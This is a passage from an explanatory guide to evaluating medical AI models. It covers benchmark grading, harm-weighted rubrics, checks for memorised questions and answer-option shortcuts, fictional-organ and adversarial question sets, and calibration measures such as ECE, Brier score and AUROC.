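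An earlier version of the study suggests that HealthBench scores depend heavily on the marking. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested the same two clinical tools and older general-purpose models. The tools' MedQA scores are identical in both versions, so the researchers probably reused the tools' answers. But the tools' HealthBench scores were 12 to 14 points higher in the earlier version, at 74.3% and 75.2%, most likely because the marking changed.

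HealthBench also has variants on which the same model can score very differently. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 55.0% on the full benchmark and 95.5% on HealthBench Consensus, where answers are graded only on points that several physicians agreed were important. The earlier study's score of 97.0% for GPT-5 also came from consensus criteria, so it isn't comparable with a score on the full benchmark.

In the earlier version, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only judge, OpenAI had made the benchmark, and an OpenAI model came first. For the 100 real queries, twelve clinicians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The three general-purpose models again did better than the two clinical tools, so the result doesn't depend entirely on an OpenAI judge.

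The sample is small, though. A score of 80% on 100 queries would have a margin of error of about eight points, so the queries separate the two groups more reliably than they rank models within a group. Spichak (2026), in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, quotes UpToDate's objection that nobody can reproduce the sample and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard to mark against. The researchers published their rubric and some sample questions, but not the full set. Keeping the rest private makes the study harder to check but keeps those queries out of future training data.

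### Cases that unfold in stages

Doctors seldom have all the information at the start of a case. They draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, then order tests to narrow it. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on this process with 29 published teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages, with questions on differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis, management and other clinical reasoning. Many questions had several correct answers, and the model had to name all of them. Nine medical students marked the answers, with one student marking each answer.

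Rao and colleagues report a failure rate, the share of questions that a model did not answer completely correctly. According to 2 Minute Medicine's summary, this rate was above 80% for every model on differential diagnosis. On final diagnosis it was below 40%. Average accuracy, which gives credit for partly right answers, was between 81% and 90% for all the models.

An all-or-nothing rule can produce a high failure rate from fairly good answers. Suppose a question requires ten decisions about which conditions to include, and a model makes each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), so its failure rate is 80%. A failure rate that high makes the weakness in differential diagnosis look more severe than it is, though even with partial credit it was the weakest area in the study, about 21 points below final diagnosis.

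Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, says in its press release that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time. Partial credit probably also explains how that figure is compatible with a failure rate of up to 40%.

Rao and colleagues argue that models settle on one diagnosis too early. The failure rate can't show this, because an answer fails whether it leaves out a condition or includes an extra one. The study has no human comparison, so it's unclear how often doctors would list exactly the conditions in the answer key. Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning modes off, which may have made some models perform worse.

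Their main score, PrIME-LLM, is meant to favour models that do well at every stage. They plot a model's accuracy in the five areas on five evenly spaced spokes, join the points and divide the area of the resulting shape by the largest possible area. If a₁ to a₅ are the accuracies in order around the plot, this works out as:

PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

A model with the same accuracy in every area therefore scores that accuracy squared. The models' PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, a wider spread than their accuracies. Rao and colleagues present this as an advantage, but squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81, so squaring alone would widen the spread by about this much. The penalty for uneven performance is small. A model with 95% accuracy in four areas and 50% in the fifth averages 86% and scores 0.73, while a model with 86% in every area scores 0.74.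 The two measures also rank the 21 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. An evaluator who wants to find a weak stage should look at the five accuracies separately.

All-or-nothing marking makes more sense when a task is useful only if every step is right. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, in which an AI agent works through 100 cases in a simulated patient-record system. The agent succeeds on a case only if it passes every check, and there are 670 checks in all, or about seven per case. An agent that passes each check 90% of the time would therefore complete about half of the cases. This marking is fair if a missed step means that the patient never gets the drug.

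### Grading for harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) graded answers by how much harm they could do to the patient, because a missed urgent referral matters more than a missed routine blood test. Its 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, come from real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice.

To build the rubrics, Wu and colleagues had eight language models suggest good and bad actions for each case. Physicians helped to merge and check the suggestions, which left 4,249 actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians then rated each action on a nine-point scale, judging how harmful it would be to take a wrong action or omit a right one. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three agreed, and otherwise moved it to a lower level, so the reported rates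 of severe harm are conservative.

In the 2026 version of the study, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had potential for severe harm, depending on the system. Recommending nothing would have had that potential in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. *Cura 1T* shows a similar pattern, but in this study physicians had judged the missing actions important to the patient's safety.

The best systems made severe errors in only about three cases in 100, too few to rank them reliably. Wu and colleagues added 1,000 variants of the cases, changing details that should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on these, so part of each model's performance depended on how the case was described. But because the variants come from the same 100 cases, they provide less information than 1,000 new cases would.

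A language model also graded the answers in NOHARM, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.804 between the model and physicians and 0.784 between physicians. The model had the fairly narrow task of matching recommendations to a list of actions that physicians had already rated, so this result may not carry over to judging whether an answer is clear or complete.

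Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 American physicians, who each worked through six of the cases. Physicians who could consult GPT-5.4 did better than those with conventional resources. But they often left out good recommendations that the model had made, and they scored below the leading models working alone. The physicians were generalists, so the study does not show that the models match specialists.

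Nearly all of this evidence reflects well-resourced health systems. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) instead compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 open-ended cases from Kenya. Without knowing who had written each answer, panels of physicians rated it from 1 to 5 in 11 areas, including accuracy, safety and suitability for the local setting. Such ratings can credit good answers that a rubric's writers did not anticipate, but they depend more on the individual grader's judgement.

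### How the rankings compare

Among leading models, rank on exam questions poorly predicts rank on open-ended ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on MedQA in the *Nature Medicine* comparison, but on HealthBench Professional it only matched physicians and scored below GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, has one of the highest scores on MedXpertQA's text questions. In the first version of NOHARM, however, it was only average for safety among non-OpenAI models, because it recommended few actions and left out important ones. GPT-5 also recommended few actions, and its safety score improved when Wu and colleagues prompted it to recommend more.

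Results for clinical tools differ between studies. OpenEvidence and UpToDate did worse than general-purpose models in the *Nature Medicine* comparison, whereas the four clinical tools in the newer NOHARM study made fewer severe errors than the general-purpose models. The choice of tools may explain part of the difference. ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* reports that a tool called LiSA led the first NOHARM ranking with 62.3%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (59.9%) and GPT-5 (58.3%). That ranking did not include OpenEvidence or UpToDate.

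The marking also differs, with HealthBench giving credit for communication and for adapting to the person asking, and NOHARM counting only the recommended actions. In NOHARM, prompting for complete recommendations helped the general-purpose models but made the clinical tools worse. A hospital should therefore test the product it plans to use, with the instructions its staff will use, and decide in advance whether it cares most about harmful omissions, clear explanations or something else.

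### Confidence in a partly right answer

Measuring calibration requires deciding which answers count as right. Multiple-choice questions have an answer key, but an open-ended answer can be safe but incomplete, or thorough but with one dangerous mistake.

Whether a model's stated confidence is calibrated depends on what it is taken to predict. Suppose a model answers 100 open-ended questions and states 70% confidence each time. Its answers earn 70% of the rubric points on average, 80 contain no dangerous error, and 20 are complete. The 70% is perfectly calibrated as a prediction of the average score, 10 points too low as the probability of avoiding a dangerous error, and 50 points too high as the probability of a complete answer.

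An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by choosing one yes-or-no outcome before the test, such as "the answer contains no potentially severe error", and asking the model for the probability of that outcome. This suits a hospital deciding which answers staff may use, but it discards a lot of detail, and severe errors may be rare. If a system makes them in 3 of 100 cases, the evaluator has far too few failures to check its confidence. Asking the model to predict its rubric score keeps more detail, but the model does not see the rubric, so a poor prediction may only mean that it weighted the points differently.

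Grading mistakes also distort the result. If a model assigns 100% confidence to 100 acceptable answers and a grader wrongly fails ten, the model will look 10 percentage points overconfident. Having two physicians independently grade a sample of the answers gives an idea of how large this effect could be.

An evaluator can also ask for a confidence in each statement in the answer. A doctor could then see high confidence in the diagnosis but low confidence in the dose. But this covers only what the model has written, and most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. A model could be well calibrated on every recommendation it makes and still leave out that the patient needs to go to the emergency department. To catch that, the evaluator has to ask separately how likely the answer is to leave out something important, and check the reply against a rubric that lists what the answer should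 include.

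## Checking for memorised questions and answer-format shortcuts

A model can pick the right option by using medical knowledge, a question memorised from training, or cues in the answer options. Accuracy scores don't distinguish between these, but only medical knowledge helps with a new patient. Evaluators tell them apart by changing one thing about the test at a time and checking whether the score falls.

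Nananukul and Kejriwal checked for both memorisation and answer-format shortcuts. They gave 14 models 3,076 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedBullets in the usual multiple-choice format. They then ran 2,576 of these questions twice more, once without the options and once with only the options, leaving out PubMedQA because its options are always yes, no and maybe. Their main comparisons cover 12 of the models. The other two, added to study the effect of model size, behaved similarly.

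### Rebuilding a question from its options

In the options-only run, the model received the four options and had to write the question they belonged to. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model that was not among the 14 tested, judged whether the new question tested the same knowledge as the original. The options alone give little information about the original question, so Nananukul and Kejriwal treat a match as a possible sign that the model had memorised it.

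| Model | Accuracy with options (%) | Accuracy without options (%) | Questions rebuilt (%) | Accuracy on rebuilt questions (%) | Accuracy on the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8 | 65.9 | 25.9 | 93.2 | 88.6 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6 | 60.7 | 26.8 | 94.0 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9 | 60.0 | 21.1 | 92.3 | 88.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1 | 48.5 | 17.9 | 92.8 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 30.1 | 9.3 | 74.5 | 61.6 |
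| Mean of twelve models | 82.3 | 50.9 | 18.0 | 88.4 | 81.0 |

*The last two columns give multiple-choice accuracy.*

The two strongest models rebuilt about one question in four. The more accurate models also rebuilt more questions (a correlation of 0.87 across the twelve models), as one would expect if memory were inflating the scores. But accuracy held up on the questions the models could not rebuild.

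Even if memory explained the whole gap between the last two columns, it would add little to the scores. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 89.6% overall and 88.0% on the questions it couldn't rebuild. Difficulty also explains the gap better than memory does, because an easy question is both easier to answer and easier to rebuild from its options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, the models that had rebuilt it were about as likely to get it right as those that hadn't (odds ratio 1.07, where 1 means no difference).

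A model may also be able to rebuild a question from its answer options without having memorised it. Given the options measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, for example, anyone with medical training might guess that the question describes a child with a rash. The judge accepted a rebuilt question if it tested the same point in different words, and the accepted questions recovered only 18.5% of the original wording on average. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 120 accepted questions in two independent runs. In both runs, it rated 107 of them as guessable from the options and textbook knowledge, and found no distinctive detail that only memory could have supplied. This check is fairly weak, though, because the prompt had told the models rebuilding the questions not to invent patient details, so a model that remembered the patient's age could have left it out.

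A stricter check gave each model the first half of 180 questions to finish, once with the benchmark named and once with the text identified only as a medical exam question. Naming the benchmark made no difference to how closely the endings matched the originals. Nearly word-for-word endings were rare, at 10 of 2,160 with the name and 4 of 2,160 without it. So these models seldom reproduce benchmark questions, though a model could still have memorised an answer without the wording.

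Rebuilding can also miss questions that a model did memorise. Benchmark files usually print the question before its options, so a model may learn to continue from question to answer without being able to work backwards. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models they knew had trained on the questions, hiding one answer option and asking the model to supply it. After training on MedQA, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B reproduced 18.8% of the hidden MedQA options exactly, but it had already reproduced 14.2% before training. Llama 3 8B went from 6.5% before training to 9.4% after.

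Both models failed on more than 80% of questions that they had certainly been trained on, so a failure is poor evidence that a question is new. A success is only slightly better evidence of memorisation, because the models did almost as well before the extra training. MedQA may also have been in their original training data, which would make the results from before the extra training hard to interpret.

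An evaluator can improve the rebuilding test by including newly written questions. If a model rebuilds 27% of the public questions and 20% of new ones in the same style, only the 7-point difference suggests memorisation. Even with this change, the test does not replace comparing accuracy on old and new questions of equal difficulty.

### MedXpertQA's own leakage test

To check whether rewording had made the MedXpertQA questions harder to recognise, Zuo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the versions before and after. One of their measures was perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

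perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2. Memorised text tends to have a low perplexity because the model assigns a high probability to each token.

Zuo and colleagues also measured how closely GPT-4o's answers matched the written explanations that came with the original questions. They used ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order, and a second similarity score. After the rewording, ROUGE-L fell from 0.19 to 0.17 and the second score fell from 0.27 to 0.24. Using a threshold from earlier research, they concluded that the risk of leakage was low even before the rewording and lower afterwards.

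The perplexity figures cannot support this conclusion. They are about 10²¹⁸ before and 10²⁴⁷ after, but a model choosing at random from a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens would have a perplexity of only 200,000. The calculation may have left out the averaging over tokens, which would make the result grow with answer length. With an ordinary perplexity of 2.73, a 500-token answer would then give about 10²¹⁸ and a 567-token answer about 10²⁴⁷, so answers that were 13% longer could account for the entire increase.

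Zuo and colleagues calculated the perplexity of GPT-4o's answers, not of the questions, so a rise after rewording could mean only that the new questions were harder or less clear. Low overlap with the explanations is also weak evidence against memorisation, since a model can remember a question and its answer without remembering the explanation. They report no comparison with medical questions that GPT-4o had certainly seen, so it's unclear what scores a real leak would produce.

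GPT-4o was also the only model in the test, and later models may have trained on the reworded questions themselves.

### Taking the options away

In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, the twelve models scored an average of 31 points lower without the answer options, with drops ranging from 23.9 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 40.0 for MedGemma 4B. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus were level with options, but Luna was five points ahead without them. On average, each developer's larger model led its smaller one by 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without. A hospital that wants a small model to run on its own computers could therefore overestimate it by looking only at multiple-choice scores.

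Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score comes from using the options. This is probably right, but the 31-point fall overstates how much, partly because blind guessing accounts for some of it. Some exam questions also make little sense without their options, such as those that ask which of several statements is true. Others have more than one good answer, and a sensible answer that differs from the key counts as wrong. The judge seems to have applied the key well, as a licensed veterinarian reviewed 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 49.

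The models also wrote much less in the open-ended run. According to the usage records, they averaged about 2,200 tokens per question with options and 700 without, counting both the prompt and the reply. MedGemma 27B went from about 1,600 to 180, so its replies can have contained almost no reasoning. Because the two MedGemma models' scores fell the most, Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medically trained models rely more on the options. Shorter reasoning could explain those falls equally well, but it can't explain the whole effect, since Qwen 3.7 Plus used only a quarter fewer tokens and still lost 29 points.

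### Seven versions of the same question

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, tested whether models give the same answer when a question changes only in form. They used 3,154 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam benchmark. Each question has seven versions:

- the original;
- the right option moved to position D;
- the options without letters;
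- Roman numerals in place of letters;
- an instruction to select the three wrong options;
- the right option replaced with "None of the provided options";
- an open-ended question with no options.

They define two measures:

ReAcc = questions answered correctly in all seven versions / all questions

ReCon = questions given the same answer in all seven versions / all questions

In the version where the right option is replaced, "None of the provided options" counts as the right answer. Suppose a model answers all seven versions of 100 questions. It gets 58 questions right in every version, gives the same wrong answer in every version of 5, and changes its answer at least once on the other 37. Its ReAcc is 58% and its ReCon is 63% (58 + 5), roughly the same as GPT-5-mini's scores.

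| Model | Original (%) | Open-ended (%) | "None of the provided options" (%) | ReCon (%) | ReAcc (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6 | 85.8 | 64.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.1 | 83.3 | 63.5 | 61.2 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9 | 84.6 | 55.2 | 50.7 | 45.6 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 65.4 | 72.0 | 29.4 | 19.2 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.6 | 69.9 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 3.3 |

Most of the loss in ReAcc comes from one version, so the low scores are weak evidence that the models are unstable in general. A model's ReAcc cannot be higher than its accuracy on its worst version, which for all five models was "None of the provided options". GPT-5-mini scored at least 80% on each of the other six. An evaluator who sees only its ReAcc of 58% might conclude that changing letters to Roman numerals confuses it, but that change made almost no difference.

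ReCon may also make the models look slightly less stable than they are. The reasoning models answered each version of a question once, with some randomness in their output, so a few answers would have changed even if the question had stayed the same. Asking each original question several times would show how many.

ReMedQA's open-ended results differ sharply from Nananukul and Kejriwal's. Without options, GPT-OSS-120B lost 27 points in their study but only about 4 in ReMedQA, while MedGemma 4B lost 40 points in theirs and gained 5 in ReMedQA. The question sets overlap heavily, so the difference must come mainly from how the researchers ran and marked the tests. In ReMedQA, Cocchieri and colleagues removed questions that did not work without options, rewrote the final sentence of the rest, and asked the models to reason before answering. A judge then matched each free-text answer to the nearest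 of the original options, so a vague answer could still count as right. Nananukul and Kejriwal required the answer to match the key.

How far scores fall when the options are removed therefore depends heavily on the marking, and neither the 31-point fall nor the 4-point one is a fixed property of language models. For clinical use, the evaluator has to decide how specific an answer must be. "An antibiotic" might be marked as matching the right option, but a doctor couldn't prescribe from it.

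### When the right option is missing

Replacing the right option with "None of the other answers", or similar words, tests whether a model can reject a list of wrong answers. A model that has memorised the usual answer can no longer select it, and one that only picks the most plausible option will choose a wrong one. In ReMedQA, this change lowered GPT-5-mini's score by about 26 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by about 34.

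The new question can also be harder or have a different answer. Many exam questions ask for the best next step, and several of the options may be reasonable. If the best treatment is removed from the list, the second-best becomes the best available, and a doctor could defend choosing it over "None of the provided options". A model that chooses it may still understand the case. ReMedQA has no human scores on the altered questions, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

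Two additions would make the test easier to interpret. Doctors could answer a sample of the altered questions, and the evaluator could drop those on which they disagree. The evaluator could also replace a wrong option with "None of the provided options" and keep the right one. A model that does well on this version but badly when the right option is missing tends to pick the best option available. A model that does badly on both is probably reacting to the unusual wording.

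Cocchieri and colleagues tested eleven models in ReMedQA, none newer than August 2025, and limited how much the reasoning models could think. Current models may do considerably better.

### Answering without the question

Cocchieri and colleagues also asked GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B to choose the right answer after seeing only the options. The models typically scored 40% to 50%, where guessing would give 25%, so something in the options helps. The right option may be more specific than the others, or the models may be able to infer the question from the list. They may also remember the original question.

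A high score from the answer options alone indicates a fault in the questions more than in the model. It shows that the model can use cues in the options, but not that it relies on them when it has the full question. A good student might also guess well from the options alone and still read the question carefully in the exam.

This check is especially important for MedXpertQA's text set because language models wrote many of its wrong options, while the right ones came from the original exams. If models can tell the two kinds of writing apart, they could score much better than chance without knowing the medicine.

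### Questions about an organ that does not exist

Testing models on a fictional subject prevents them from relying on memorised answers or real medical knowledge. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented an organ called the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote four-option questions from it, for a total of 488 questions. The models tested had never seen the textbooks, so they could not have known the answers.

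The models still averaged 64% across the English questions and their French translations. Two physicians who tried 100 of the English questions each scored 27%, about what guessing would give, and said they had mostly guessed. Models that did better on MedQA also tended to do better on the Glianorex questions. This suggests that the two tests partly measure the same skill, which on the Glianorex questions can't be knowledge of the subject.

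Griot and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, which got 70% of the questions right, to investigate why models scored so highly. It got 46.5% right when given only the options, so the question text must have added useful clues. Its written reasoning sometimes included the argument that highly specific options are often correct in exams. The reasoning also contained made-up facts about the Glianorex and applied what is true of real autoimmune diseases to the invented ones. Reasoning from real diseases is not always a fault, because a doctor who meets a new disease also has to reason from known ones.

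Another possible explanation is that the language models that wrote the questions left cues in the wording that other language models pick up and people do not. Exam questions written by people may contain fewer of these cues. Griot and colleagues used two question writers to make sure that the result did not depend on how one model writes, but both were language models. The 64% therefore does not measure how much of a MedQA score comes from test-taking skill. It does show that a model can score far above chance on a convincing medical test with no knowledge of its subject.

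Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the newest is the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 used in the follow-up tests. Newer models might score higher because they are better at finding cues, or lower if they are more willing to say that the organ does not exist, since the multiple-choice format gives no credit for that answer. An evaluator who repeats the test should add "I don't know" as an option.

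### Questions that work against habit

A model may also apply a familiar pattern to a case where it doesn't fit. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a set of 100 questions written to provoke this mistake. One describes a patient on a blood thinner, which usually suggests bleeding in the brain. That answer is impossible here because the patient was born without a brain.

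Other questions leave out a fact the doctor needs and offer the option of seeking more information. That option appears in 53 of the 100 questions. Others give a test result near the usual cut-off for treatment, in a patient for whom that cut-off doesn't apply. At least two of three physicians had to agree that a new medical graduate could reasonably answer each question, so the medical knowledge involved is basic.

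Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. On a question about measuring blood pressure in a patient with amputated limbs, o1's answer included the claim that special cuffs can measure it on the forehead. The models repeated the same wrong answers across runs, which made them look more certain than they should have been.

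The physicians' scores are some evidence against the objection that the questions are just harder. Models like o1 do better than most doctors on licensing exams, and harder questions alone would not put doctors ahead. But five physicians is a small sample. If the reported standard error of 5.3 points reflects the differences between them, the average for doctors in general could plausibly be between about 51% and 81%. The low end of this range is no higher than DeepSeek-R1's score.

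Some answers may also be debatable, especially on whether a doctor has enough information to act. Kim and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, and consistently wrong on eight. They argue that faulty questions would have made the model's answers less consistent, and they found no systematic flaws when they read the questions that both the physicians and the model had missed. This isn't conclusive, because a model can also give the same answer every time to a question with a wrong key.

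Kim and colleagues chose the questions to expose one kind of failure, so a score of 52% doesn't measure how often that failure happens in a clinic. They acknowledge that such cases are unlikely in practice. They tested models from around the end of 2024 and left newer reasoning models to future work. The questions have been public since then, so a higher score from a current model could reflect better reasoning or training on these examples. A hospital would learn more by writing its own versions, such as a question about a common presentation in which one detail rules out the usual treatment.

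### Taking the image away

Evaluators can also check for shortcuts by removing only the image from questions that include one. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), the preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, tested six leading models, including GPT-5, on six benchmarks that combine images and text. The Microsoft researchers found that the models often answered correctly without the image. The models also changed their answers after trivial changes to the prompt and gave convincing but wrong explanations. Newer models could be as fragile as older ones, or more so, despite higher scores.

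A model may use sound reasoning to answer an image question correctly without the image, because the text describes what the image shows or the patient's history is enough for a diagnosis. To estimate how much of a model's score without images comes from such reasoning, doctors can answer the same questions without the images. On the questions that the doctors cannot answer this way, the model should score no better than chance. A higher score suggests that it has memorised the questions or is using cues in the options.

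The evaluator should also read the model's full response. The response should state that the image is missing, even if it also suggests a likely answer. If it describes a shadow on an X-ray the model never received, that evidence is fabricated, whether or not the final answer is right.

When a model's answers change after the prompt is altered, question difficulty is a less likely explanation. If reordering the options leaves the medical content unchanged, a doctor's answer should stay the same. Some of the model's answers would still change by chance, so the evaluator needs to compare these results with repeated runs of the original prompt. The models in the preprint date from 2025 or earlier, so its results do not show whether the newest models have the same weaknesses.

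### Which checks to run first

The evaluator should start with the easiest checks, which need no new questions. One is to run the test with only the answer options. Another, for questions with images, is to remove the images. If the model still scores well above chance, the evaluator can rewrite or drop the questions that can be answered without the missing information.

The next check, for memorisation, compares a model's accuracy on public questions with its accuracy on new ones written by clinicians in the same style. Some doctors should also answer both sets, to show whether they are equally hard. The sets need to be fairly large, because even with 200 questions in each and accuracy around 80%, a difference of less than about eight points could be due to chance.

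The evaluator can then change the format by reordering the options, removing them, or replacing the correct one with "None of the provided options". These checks need fewer questions because the model answers the same ones each time. If 40 out of 300 answers go from right to wrong and 10 go from wrong to right, accuracy has fallen by 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.5. A few doctors should also answer a sample of the changed questions.

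| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model does well with only the options | The options contain cues, or the model remembers them | Rewrite the options and repeat the test on new questions |
| The model does worse on new questions, but doctors do not | It had partly memorised the old questions | Use its score on the new questions |
| The model and doctors both do worse on new questions | The new questions are harder | Match the difficulty before drawing a conclusion |
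| Answers change with the option order more often than in repeated runs | The model is sensitive to the format | Test it in the format that staff will use |
| The model does worse without options, but doctors do not | It relies on the options | Use its open-ended score |
| The model and doctors both do worse without options | The questions need their options, or the marking is too strict | Rewrite the questions or accept more answers |
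| The model does worse only when the right option is missing | It settles for the best available option, or the altered question is unfair | Keep only altered questions on which doctors agree |

A model that passes all these checks may still do badly on unfamiliar medical content, which needs a separate test. Before assessing the model's confidence, the evaluator should also remove faulty questions, because a well-founded answer that doesn't match the answer key would make the model look overconfident.

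## Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

After removing faulty and memorised questions, the evaluator has a list of answers, each marked right or wrong and paired with the model's confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely confidence matches accuracy, and AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score depends on both.

### Three measures on ten answers

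Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | +10 points |
| 70% | 3 | 1 | 33% | +37 points |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 50% | −10 points |

To calculate ECE, the evaluator groups answers with similar confidence, usually into ten bands of equal width, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

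Here n is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in group m, and accₘ and confₘ are the group's accuracy and mean confidence. The ten answers give an ECE of 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18. The model's mean confidence is 74%, 14 points above its accuracy of 60%. The ECE is larger than this difference because the formula uses the absolute value of each gap, so underconfidence in one group doesn't cancel overconfidence in another.

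The Brier score needs no groups:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The sum over the ten answers is 2.44, so the score is 0.244.

Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) show in *Just how sure are you?* that overstating confidence never improves the expected Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected score is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c². Its derivative with respect to c is 2c − 2p, which is zero when c = p, so the best confidence to state is the true probability.

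A model that always stated its overall accuracy, a, as its confidence would have a Brier score of a(1 − a), which is 0.24 at 60% accuracy. The model in the example scores 0.244, so its ten varied confidences are slightly worse than stating 60% every time.

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

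Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 13 pairs, and 7 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is 16.5/24 = 0.69.

ECE is the least stable of the three because it depends on how answers are grouped by confidence. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) point out that most answers from very overconfident models fall in the highest-confidence group, leaving too few in the others for reliable estimates. They prefer adaptive calibration error, which uses groups with equal numbers of answers.

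### Stated confidence and token probability

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model to rate it. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, told models to give the letter of their answer and then a confidence score from 0 to 100. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked for the score in a second message that included the model's answer. Other researchers use scales of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, which produce more tied scores.

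The alternative is to read the probability that the model gives to the letter of its answer. Suppose that, on a question with four options, the next token is B with a probability of 0.72, one of the other three letters with 0.18, and something else with 0.10. The raw confidence in B is 72%. Dividing by the total for the four letters, 0.90, raises it to 80%. Bentegeac and colleagues used the raw figure. After rescaling, confidence in the chosen option cannot be below 25% with four options or 10% with ten, so results from question sets with different numbers of options are not directly comparable.

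In 2024, Bentegeac and colleagues compared the two methods by giving 2,522 MedQA questions to nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.70, while token probability had one between 0.70 and 0.87. The models mostly stated multiples of five above 80, which left few values for separating right answers from wrong ones.

GPT-4o had the best AUROC with both methods. The token probability threshold that best separated its right answers from its wrong ones rounds to 100%. Answers above this threshold were right 98% of the time and those below it 66% of the time, so even an answer with a probability of 99% fell in the less accurate group. The researchers chose the threshold using these same questions, so it would probably work a little less well on new ones.

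Token probability also often overstates accuracy. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on 1,552 questions from Spain's exam for specialty training. Mean confidence was 91% to 99%, but accuracy was 62% to 76%, and ECE was 0.21 to 0.29. Two of the models were Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma-3-27B with extra medical training. The extra training made the model less overconfident but also less accurate, and did not improve its AUROC.

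Evaluators can't always get token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their providers did not supply these probabilities at the time. Token probabilities can also mislead when the model reasons before answering. Such a model has usually stated its conclusion before it writes the answer letter, so the letter's probability may be close to 1 even if the conclusion is wrong. In free-text answers, the probability is split between different wordings. Semantic entropy addresses this by comparing the meanings of repeated answers.

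### Why harder questions expose poor calibration

Model B in the earlier hospital example stated 90% confidence for every answer. Such a model might get these results on an exam-style set and then on an expert-level one:

| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 24% | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.5 |

The low ECE on the easier set only reflects the high accuracy there. AUROC is 0.5 both times because every pair is a tie.

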